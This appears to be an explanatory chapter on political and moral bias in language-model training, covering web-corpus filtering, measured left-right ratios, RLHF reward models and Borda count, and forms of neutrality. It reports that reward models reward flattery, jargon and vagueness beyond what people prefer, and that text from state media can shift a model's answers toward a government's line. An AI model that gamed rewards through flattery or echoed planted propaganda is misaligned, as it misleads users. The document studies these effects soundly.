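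Values can also determine which of those claims anyone can check. A lender that deletes rejected applications to save money may never learn how its borrowers differ from the people it turned away. There is still a true repayment rate for all its applicants, but the lender can't find it because it deleted the records. Critics can still object to the deletion even if they can't prove that the loan book is biased.

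## Political and cultural slant in pretraining text

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, much of it from the web. People who call this text politically biased usually mean that one side wrote too much of it, which implies that there is a right share. A lender can decide that its data should represent its applicants, but there is no obvious population that a collection of text (a corpus) should represent.

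### What a web corpus is a sample of

Suppose a country has 1,000 adults, and half of them support a new tax. Online, 100 supporters write an average of 30 pages each about the tax, and 50 opponents write an average of 20. A language model has 400 users in the country, 160 of whom support the tax.

| Population | What counts equally | Support for the tax |
|---|---|---|
| All text | Each page | 75% |
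| All writers | Each person who writes online | 67% |
| All living people | Each adult | 50% |
| The model's users | Each person who uses the model | 40% |

"Representative text" could be representative of all text, all writers, all adults or the users. The pages as they stand represent all text. A developer would have to count each opponent's page 1.5 times to represent all writers, three times to represent all adults, and four and a half times to represent the users. The last two weightings also assume that people who write speak for those on their side who don't, which the pages can't confirm because they contain nothing by people who don't write.

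Every choice of whose views the training text should represent has drawbacks. Sampling from all text is easiest, but it gives the most weight to the people who write the most. Representing only living people leaves out the dead, who wrote most classic literature. There is a good case for representing the model's users because the model serves them, but when the developer collects the text, it doesn't yet know who they will be.

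Much of the web belongs to organisations rather than individuals. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million English-language websites that had a page describing their creators. Three quarters belonged to organisations, and most of those the researchers could locate were in the United States or the United Kingdom. If every living person should count equally in training data, it isn't clear how much weight a company's website should get.

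Governments also affect what text is available online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, a dataset paper from October 2026, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. TildeOpen's developers filter the Russian-language data for their language model. Russia restricts what it calls LGBT propaganda, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian web text on such topics therefore reflects "legal suppression of the alternatives" more than what society thinks. Their standard seems to be what Russian speakers would write if they were free to. Nobody can sample that text, and even a perfect sample of the actual Russian web would be biased by this standard.

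### From the crawl to the corpus

Developers don't train on the web as they find it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started with 245 billion web pages, removed exact copies, and separated the rest by subject and language. It measured the remaining English text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Stage | English text left | What the stage favours |
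|---|---|---|
| After sorting by subject and language | 100.8 trillion tokens | Pages that a crawler can reach and a program recognises as English |
| After removing near-copies | 47.0 trillion | Distinct texts, however often people repeat them |
| After rule-based filters | 14.9 trillion | Pages with the usual form of prose |
| After a quality classifier | 6.7 trillion | Pages that resemble those a judge approved |

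Less than 7% of the English text survived, so the choices made at each stage matter a great deal.

Slant can enter pretraining text as early as the web crawl. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *State media control influences large language models* that state-owned news outlets often have no paywall, while many commercial publishers are making their work harder to access. An open crawl therefore tends to collect more of the government's account of events than a newspaper reader would see.

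Language filters can remove English pages from places where people mix languages, because they treat each page as if it were in only one language. Lucy and colleagues also found that these filters give low scores to online shops, whose pages often consist of product names.

Removing copies changes the population from all pages to all distinct texts. If 2,000 of the 3,000 pages supporting the invented tax were copies of one leaflet, removing them would cut support from 75% to about 50%. But a text can spread without anyone copying the whole page. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, and found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These documents made up 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came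 from a known government or news site.

Rule-based filters check features such as a page's length and how often it repeats itself. When Lucy and colleagues applied a widely used set of these rules, it removed 19% of pages from legal websites and 47% from women's fashion websites. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Reflection AI found that similar rules would have removed more than 80% of the technical web text it kept. It wanted a model that was good at coding and reasoning, so it wrote separate rules for those subjects.

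### What a quality score measures

OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with a classifier that scored pages by how much they resembled Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a copy of this filter on articles from US high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI favouring those students, because the filter scored writing like theirs more highly. The test shows selection by social background, which may bring political selection with it, but school newspapers aren't enough to measure how much.

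An ideal classifier of this kind ranks a page by how common its type is in the reference set divided by how common that type is on the web. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows that such classifiers therefore mostly don't work by finding more text like the reference set. Suppose recipes make up 20% of both the reference set and the web, while chemistry notes make up 2% of the reference set and 0.5% of the web. Recipes get a ratio of 1 and chemistry notes a ratio of 4, so the classifier prefers the notes, even though the reference set has ten times as many recipes.

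Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on increasingly selective subsets of the web. The models generally improved at answering school science questions, but with most reference sets they eventually got worse at predicting the reference text. Filtering helped mainly by removing poor text. The filter's scores also behaved more like measures of a page's style or subject than of its usefulness for training. A political opinion could therefore raise a page's score just by being more common in the reference set than on the web, although the study did not test this.

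Different classifiers also disagree about quality. Reflection AI tested two popular public classifiers on a small set of pages that its staff had labelled good or bad, including difficult cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. They scored 0.65 and 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that much harmful text remained after quality filtering.

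Developers accept these side effects because filtering makes training more efficient. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering is necessary. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The strictest version kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the whole sample when trained for long enough.

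This weakens the argument that developers must discard most people's writing to get a capable model, though not by much yet. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10^30 computing operations. By the standard approximation, that is roughly 300,000 times what Beam's pretraining used. They also measured how well models predict text and answer test questions, not which opinions the models express. Random strings of letters did large models little harm, but they accept that false text written to look like good text could, though they found little of it in Common Crawl. State-scripted news could be an example of such text, and looser filters would not remove it.

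### Counting left and right

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) provides the most direct evidence on political slant. The researchers chose three open models whose training data do not overlap, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, and drew random samples of documents from their training datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two other language models then labelled each document left, right or neutral.

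| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Tuning OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preference data | Tuning OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

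About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, and the most lopsided ratios came from the smaller datasets that developers use to tune a model after pretraining.

The sampling error is small. For example, the 95% interval for Dolma 3's ratio runs from 1.73 to 1.82. But calling the ratio a bias implies that it should be one to one, and Ceron and colleagues say explicitly that they are not arguing for equal balance. To show selection bias, researchers would have to compare the ratio with that of a chosen population, such as all English web pages or all English-speaking adults. Heavy filtering doesn't seem to explain the skew, since the two least curated datasets, RefinedWeb and The Pile, have higher ratios than Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3. Even a corpus that exactly matched its population could seem unfair to someone who thinks training data should represent both sides equally, but that is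 a complaint about a normative disparity.

As a check, the researchers counted documents from 94 popular US news outlets that human annotators had rated for political leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the documents, depending on the dataset. This supports the direction of the result, but most of the imbalance was already in the list of outlets, since 74 of the 94 (79%) leaned left.

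Classification errors could make the true ratio higher or lower than the measured one. On a test set of news articles, the classifier recognised 59% of left-leaning articles and 75% of right-leaning ones. If it missed documents in Dolma 3 at the same rates and made no other mistakes, the true ratio would be 1.77 × 0.75/0.59, or about 2.25. On a smaller test set of web documents, it recognised 81% and 89%, which would give a ratio of about 1.9.

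Mistakes on neutral documents could matter more, because there are so many neutral documents. Suppose 2% of Dolma 3 is neutral documents that the classifier labelled left or right. If half of them went to each side, removing them would leave 2.84% of the corpus labelled left and 1.17% labelled right, a ratio of 2.4. If seven eighths went to the left, the ratio would be only 1.1. The web test set contained no neutral documents, so it can't be used to tell which split is more realistic. In the news test, the classifier wrongly labelled about 140 articles as left and 120 as right, which makes a roughly even split more plausible.

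The classifier's labels are also narrower than "left" and "right" suggest, because its instructions define them by US party positions and vocabulary, such as "estate tax" versus "death tax". An earlier study, *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024), found that GPT-4 rated news outlets slightly further left than a human rating service did, so a classifier can place the centre differently from people.

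### From slanted text to slanted answers

Ceron and colleagues then asked whether models express the opinions in their training data. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one in favour of free childcare, and grouped them into eight policy issues. They asked each model about every statement 2,160 times, varying the wording. They scored the model's stance from −1, if it always opposed a policy, to 1, if it always supported it.

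Another language model classified documents in the training data as supporting or opposing each policy. The data's stance on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of the two. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so the stance is (839 − 217)/1,056, or 0.59.

The models' stances correlated with those in their data at an average of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For OLMo 3 the correlation was above 0.9 at every stage, including before tuning, and for Falcon2 it was 0.88. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model often gave no valid answer.

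Each of these correlations rests on only eight points, and the interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The eight issues also aren't independent. Four are policies that the researchers class as left-wing, such as more social welfare, and four are ones they class as right-wing, such as less migration. RefinedWeb supports the first four on balance and opposes the others. By the published document counts, a model that took the left-wing side of every issue equally strongly would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, higher than Falcon2's. So a high correlation mostly reflects that both the text and the model lean left, and is weak evidence that the model learned how strongly its text leans on each issue.

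That shared fact still matters, because a model that leaned right on everything would have had a strong negative correlation. But *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model's position on a particular topic can differ from its average ideology. For example, a model that is liberal overall could be conservative about climate change.

The correlations also can't show that each model got its stances from its own data, because the stances in the four pretraining datasets are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. The published figures imply that Falcon2 has a correlation of at least about 0.7 with Dolma 3, which it never trained on. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what effect changing the data would have.

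### Changing the text

The estimand here is how far a model's stance would move if its pretraining text had a different ratio of left to right and everything else stayed the same. An experiment to identify it would have four steps:

1. Build two versions of a corpus, one with the existing ratio and one with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents.
2. Match the versions on topic, source, date and length. Without this, removing left-leaning documents would also remove much of the text on renewable energy and housing, while right-leaning ones say more about taxation and gun laws.
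3. Train several models from scratch on each version, with different random starting points and identical tuning.
4. Compare the models' stances, issue by issue.

The change would involve less than 2% of the documents in Dolma 3. Training the models is the expensive part, and Waight and colleagues give this as one reason they didn't run a similar experiment on state media. Ceron and colleagues leave the effect of changing the data to future work.

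Researchers have also tested the effect of slanted text by training a finished model further, which takes less computing than training a new one. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) did this with two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and six partisan collections of news and social media. The models generally shifted toward the slant of the text. Most shifts were small, though left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa by six points on the social scale of the Political Compass, a questionnaire whose scales run from −10 to 10.

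Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta with little Chinese in its training data, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news matched to it by topic and date, or random documents from CulturaX. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The matched news had a weaker effect, so coverage of the same events doesn't fully explain the result. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on random text still called China an autocracy, while the one trained on scripted news called it a democracy.

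This experiment shows that text can cause a political slant, and that its content matters as well as its language. It doesn't measure the size of the effect in ordinary pretraining, where such articles are mixed with trillions of other words instead of being added together at the end. All three kinds of text, including the random documents, made the model more favourable to the government, so some of the change came from training on Chinese web text in general. The experiment varied who wrote the news, not the balance of left and right, so it doesn't show how Falcon2 would answer if RefinedWeb had as many right-leaning documents as left-leaning ones.

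## Preference data and moral judgement

After pretraining, developers collect preference data. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model that can score any answer. They then adjust the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

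Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a rater prefers y to z is

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

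Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain how the scores then change the language model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability of y × e^(β × r(y))

where β is a number the developer chooses. The larger it is, the more a small difference in scores matters.

### What the scores estimate

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each answer has a single level of quality, which raters perceive with some random error. The developer is then estimating that level, and disagreement between raters is noise. This may be roughly true when raters judge which of two summaries is clearer. But raters who disagree about politics may understand both answers perfectly and want different things. The developer could then be trying to find out which answer most people prefer, which one benefits people most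 on average, or which one is right.

Suppose a user asks about a new tax. The model can argue for it (a), set out both sides (b) or argue against it (c). Of the people the developer wants to represent, 60% rank the answers a, b, c from best to worst, and 40% rank them b, c, a. The developer asks all of them to compare each pair of answers, so there is no selection bias, and records every choice correctly.

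By majority vote, a wins, because 60% prefer it to b and 60% prefer it to c. Another method, called Borda count after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, adds up each answer's share of the votes against the others:

- a: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- b: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- c: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

By this count, b wins. A reward model fitted to the same choices also puts b first, with scores of about 0.31 for b, 0 for a and −1.24 for c. These scores imply the wrong share for every pair:

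| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted scores imply |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42.4% |
| a over c | 60% | 77.6% |
| b over c | 100% | 82.4% |

No scores could match all three shares. If a scored higher than b, the formula would require a to beat c more often than b does, but a doesn't. If the language model originally gave each answer a third of the time, with β = 5 it would now give b 82% of the time and a only 18%, although most people prefer a.

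Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain this agreement with Borda count in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that standard reward learning ranks answers by Borda count when there are unlimited comparisons, every pair is equally common, and the model can give each answer any score.

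The table shows why. The fitted shares are wrong for each pair, but they add up to the right total for each answer. For answer a, the fitted shares of 42.4% and 77.6% add up to 1.2, as do the actual shares of 60% and 60%. The totals must match at the best fit, because otherwise changing an answer's score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score also has a higher fitted total, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

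Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to rank the answers a, c, b, the totals would be 1.2 for a, 1.0 for c and 0.8 for b, so their favourite, a, would win.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25.1% for one trained on both. The mixed data didn't record which instruction each rater had followed, so the model trained on it combined two aims as though they were one.

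### Average benefit is not identified

A developer might defend b as the answer that does people the most good overall. The choices can't show whether it does. Suppose people's benefit from each answer runs from 0 to 10. Both sets of numbers below would produce exactly the same rankings:

| | Benefit to the 60% from a, b, c | Benefit to the 40% from a, b, c | Average for a | Average for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
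| The 40% badly need to avoid a | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 9 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| The 60% badly need a | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use comparisons alone to rank answers by their average benefit to users, however many comparisons there are. They illustrate this with a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, while a few need that information to afford college. Each comparison counts equally, whether it reflects a slight preference or an urgent need.

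Asking each rater to rank more than two answers can help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify the different types of rater in a mixed group. For example, if raters split evenly on every pair, half might rank the answers a, b, c and half c, b, a, or half might rank them b, c, a and half a, c, b. Separate votes on each pair would be the same in both cases, so full rankings are needed to tell them apart. Identifying the types of rater still doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

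### What later work has changed

Later research has shown that results depend heavily on details that seem merely technical. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they train the reward model. Training then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. For the tax question, a wins two and b wins one, so taking the majority vote first changes the winner, even though it looks like data cleaning. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that standard training also respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, though in practice that evaluator may belong to the minority.

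The choice of answers to compare also affects the result. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda theorem for pairs drawn at any rate, equal or not. In their version, b gets the top score only if c makes up more than a fifth of the answers from which the developer draws its pairs. If c is rarer, a wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about a or b. A language model that produces many slightly reworded versions of c could therefore change the result. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer still has to define what counts as a near-duplicate. The developer therefore has to choose a target population of answers as well as one of raters.

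Real reward models can't give each answer whatever score fits best, because they calculate all scores with the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a model that scores answers with a weighted sum of fixed features can rank answer c above answer b even when every rater prefers b. Changing the weights to fit one comparison also changes the scores in others, so common comparisons, or those between very different answers, can outweigh a unanimous one.

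Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that more flexible models, including simple neural networks of any fixed width, can fail in the same way. They also prove that suitable comparison data can prevent the failure for the simple weighted models in an idealised case, where the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly in every direction. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead requires the fitted model to agree with raters when they are unanimous, which works whenever some set of weights can satisfy that requirement.

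Other methods don't use scores. Nash learning trains a language model to produce a mix of answers that no other mix would beat, on average, in a vote. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, the model can vary its answers instead of picking one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average benefit, better than RLHF's. But it isn't best in every case. For the tax question, it always gives a, which is the worse choice if the 40% badly need to avoid that answer.

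*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making a model's answers proportional to the groups in the population. The same rankings can therefore lead to at least three results:

| Method | Result for the tax question |
|---|---|
| Standard reward learning on individual choices | b gets the highest score |
| Majority vote on each pair, or Nash learning | a wins |
| Answers in proportion to people's first choices | a 60% of the time and b 40% |

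*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example, in which three of five people like blue best but Borda count picks red, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. Borda count can reasonably be defended because it favours widely acceptable answers, and nobody ranks b last, whereas 40% of people rank a last. Critics reply that Borda count rewards blandness. The two sides disagree about how to treat a minority, and a larger or more representative group of raters wouldn't settle that.

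### Values from the starting model

A reward model also doesn't get all its values from raters. Developers usually build one by further training an existing language model on preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the starting model still affects the reward model's scores after that training.

One study examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored possible one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists distinguish words about agency (achieving individual goals), such as "freedom" and "success", from words about communion (relationships with others), such as "love" and "friends". On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the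 Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

This comparison alone doesn't show that the starting model caused the difference, because developers who build on Llama might also use different preference data. So Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. They used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from one collection, and about 77,000 from another.

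The same difference appeared, and in the run with 77,000 comparisons it was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. More data reduced the gap across the runs, and about 100,000 comparisons largely closed it. Two other results suggest that 100,000 isn't a general threshold. When the researchers started from Qwen, a model from Alibaba, its gap with the other two remained even after about 100,000 comparisons. A pair of public reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, though their developers used a training method that may preserve more of the starting model.

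These runs are stronger evidence than the correlations Ceron and colleagues found between training text and political stances. The models in that study differed in many ways at once, but here the researchers changed the starting model and kept the preference data and training procedure the same. The runs show that the choice of starting model affects the scores. They don't show which feature of Llama or Gemma is responsible, since the two differ in size and design as well as in their pretraining text. But the difference was already present after pretraining, before developers had tuned either model to follow instructions, so later tuning can't be its only source.

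The starting model influences the reward model much as the figure the lender moved its estimate towards influenced the result for group B, except that more data usually weakens the starting model's influence. A developer could therefore sample raters perfectly and still get a reward model that leans towards "freedom" or "love" because of the starting model rather than the raters.

### Length, jargon and lists

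Reward models can also learn the wrong lesson from raters' choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery, and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to write pairs of answers to 100 questions. One answer in each pair showed more of the feature, and the two were otherwise as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

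The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. The models scored the list-formatted answer higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the preferences did not match on only about 15% of those pairs. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

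Some of this may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four models, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. A reward model can use a slight pattern like this as a shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on examples that marked the exaggerated answer as worse, which reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

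The standard here is what people prefer, and a model that rates jargon more highly than they do is biased by that standard. Whether the preference for lists is also a bias depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. The reward model was right to learn it if the aim is to measure which answer people like. But if the aim is to measure which answer is more accurate, raters who chose a list because it looked organised introduced measurement error, even though they reported their preferences honestly.

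### Whether a moral label can be mistaken

Suppose 1,000 raters compare two equally well-written answers, one saying that eating meat is wrong and the other saying that it isn't, and 600 choose the second. A wrong click is an error, but it is less clear whether a rater who understood both answers and chose the one she agreed with can be mistaken. Now suppose that, after reading more about how animals experience pain, 150 of the 600 change their minds and nobody else does, so that 55% of the raters now say eating meat is wrong.

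Moral realists can say that raters are mistaken in the ordinary sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), they hold that moral claims try to state facts and that some of these claims are true. Many add that the facts don't depend on what people think. If eating meat is wrong, the 600 labels contain measurement error, as a missed repayment does, and so do the 450 that remain after the reading. On this view, unbiased preference data would match the moral facts, which even a perfect poll of humanity might not do. But moral labels can't be checked against an independent record, as repayments can be checked against bank statements. Agreement between raters doesn't solve this, because they may all make the same mistake.

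*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that researchers who score models against moral labels tacitly assume that moral facts exist and that people can know them. It notes that philosophers dispute this, and concludes that such scoring is impossible if moral realism is false. That conclusion is right if the score is meant to measure distance from moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, but too strong if the researchers name another standard, which some other views of ethics supply.

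Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some group's standards. A rater can be wrong about what her own group's standards imply, for instance because she doesn't know how farms treat animals. But if the 1,000 raters come from two communities with different standards, then on this view no single answer is correct for all of them. Preference data can be unbiased about one named community, but the majority answer from both communities pooled together would accurately describe either one only by luck.

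The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in metaethics* (2017) describes the constructivist view that normative truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. If those conditions include knowing the relevant facts about animals, the 150 who changed their minds may well have been mistaken at first, and so may the original majority. Unbiased data would match what those agents would agree to, so a developer would have to state the conditions and try to approximate them, perhaps by informing raters and letting them deliberate. Collecting more quick ratings wouldn't help. *Constructivism, Moral* describes the objection that people can sensibly ask whether even a choice made under ideal conditions is right. A constructivist of this kind has to deny that such a choice could be wrong, because the choice is what makes the principle true.

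Expressivists have more trouble explaining how a label can be mistaken. They think the function of moral judgements is to express attitudes such as approval, not to describe facts, so a label can't be mistaken by describing something inaccurately. Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, develops a reply from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who suggests that someone can make sense of being mistaken by thinking that her judgement might not survive improvements such as more information or greater coherence. By this test, the 150 raters who changed their minds have reason to regard their first labels as mistaken, provided they think a better-informed view is a better one.

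Egan objects in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that this account lets other people be fundamentally wrong about morality but not oneself. If a rater's view would survive every change she would consider an improvement, she has no way to think that it might still be mistaken, though she can think this about someone else's equally stable view if she rejects it. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor offers a different account, on which saying "I might be mistaken" expresses moral uncertainty. That suggests recording how sure raters are as well as which answer they choose, though doubt alone doesn't show that a label is wrong.

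Gamester answers the charge of smugness by arguing that when reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it can be indeterminate which is correct. On this view, a developer can find some errors by giving raters better information and asking them again. Knowing their reasons would also help, because a choice based on a false belief about farming is more likely to change than one based on a settled view of what animals are owed. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asks annotators which moral principles, such as harm or justice, led them to call an action wrong. But if the remaining 450 and the other 550 would keep their views however much they learned and reflected, and both outlooks are reasonable, there may be no determinate right answer for either group's labels to depart from. The developer can still report accurately that 45% chose one answer and 55% the other.

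## Requirements that models be neutral

When raters split 45% to 55% over whether eating meat is wrong, a developer still has to decide what its model will tell someone who asks. Many companies and governments want the answer to be neutral. But people use the word "neutral" for several standards, and an answer that meets one often fails another.

### Five forms of neutrality

Whether a country should tax carbon emissions is a policy dispute in which people weigh today's prices and future harm differently. Whether human activity causes most of the current global warming is a politically charged but factual question, and the evidence clearly shows that it does. Suppose 60% of the public wants the tax and 70% accepts that humans cause most of the warming.

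| Form of neutrality | Should the country tax carbon? | Do humans cause most of the warming? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of opposed prompts | Equally good essays for and against, on request | Equally good essays for yes and no, on request |
| Equal space for each side | Half the answer for the tax, half against | Half the answer for yes, half for no |
| Refusal | No answer | No answer |
| Agreement with evidence | The likely effects, but no verdict | Yes |
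| Matching public opinion | In favour 60% of the time | Yes 70% of the time |

Agreement with evidence is the best of these standards for the question about warming. Equal space would suggest that scientists are evenly divided, refusal would withhold a well-established fact, and matching public opinion would produce the wrong answer 30% of the time. Evidence alone cannot settle the question about the tax. Economists can estimate how far it would cut emissions and raise prices, but whether the cut is worth the higher prices is partly a moral judgement.

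A sensible compromise would be for a developer to follow the evidence on facts and give both sides on values, but the developer would have to decide which approach each question calls for. Whether a carbon tax would destroy jobs is a factual question, but studies might conflict on it, and each side would gain if the developer treated that side's view as settled.

Giving each side equal space also requires deciding how many sides there are. Suppose some opponents of the tax want no climate policy, while others want to ban coal. Half of the model's answer favours the tax if the model divides it between supporters and opponents, but only a third does if each of the three positions gets the same space.

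A requirement that models treat opposed prompts equally is weaker than it looks, because the two answers are only compared with each other. A model passes if it writes two excellent essays, two poor ones or two full of falsehoods.

### Whether neutrality is possible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others, and argues that no model can fully achieve it. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. The middle of the political spectrum is not neutral, because moderates hold political views too. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify that an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions of the model's makers are hidden.

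These arguments show that no answer can be neutral towards every view at once, but a model may still be able to treat supporters and opponents of a carbon tax alike in some stated respect, such as the quality of the essays it writes for them. Fisher and colleagues accept something similar when they discuss alternatives to their position. They write that what political philosophers call neutrality of justification, which means defending political principles without assuming that one idea of the good life is superior, may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values like tolerance.

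They also argue on technical grounds that training text and raters can both be slanted, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer because models produce answers partly at random. The argument from randomness is weaker than the others. If the slants cancel out over many answers, the model has variance but no bias, like the lender whose samples of ten borrowers were wrong in both directions.

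Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and propose eight ways to do it at three levels:

| Level | Technique | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | It frustrates users, and the choice of facts can hint at a view |
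| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still persuade people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | It can't adapt to what a user needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | It may reinforce what users already believe |
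| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known slants | The slants remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different slants compete | Users may face contradictory answers, and some models may be unsafe |

A model that is neutral at one level may not be neutral at another. A single refusal takes no side, but a model that refuses only conservative requests is biased as a system. Even within a single answer, avoiding a question can seem to take a side. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%.

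Fisher and colleagues suggest providing system transparency through a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's economic and social leanings separately, along with possible sources of those leanings, such as its training data. Murray-Rust and colleagues similarly propose that developers describe a model's position instead of calling it unbiased.

One objection is that an impossible ideal should not guide design. Fisher and colleagues answer with a remark by the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Similarly, engineers can't build a perfectly accurate thermometer, but they can tell which of two thermometers is better because there is a true temperature to compare the readings with. Neutrality has no single standard like this, so what counts as closer to neutral depends on which form of neutrality someone has in mind.

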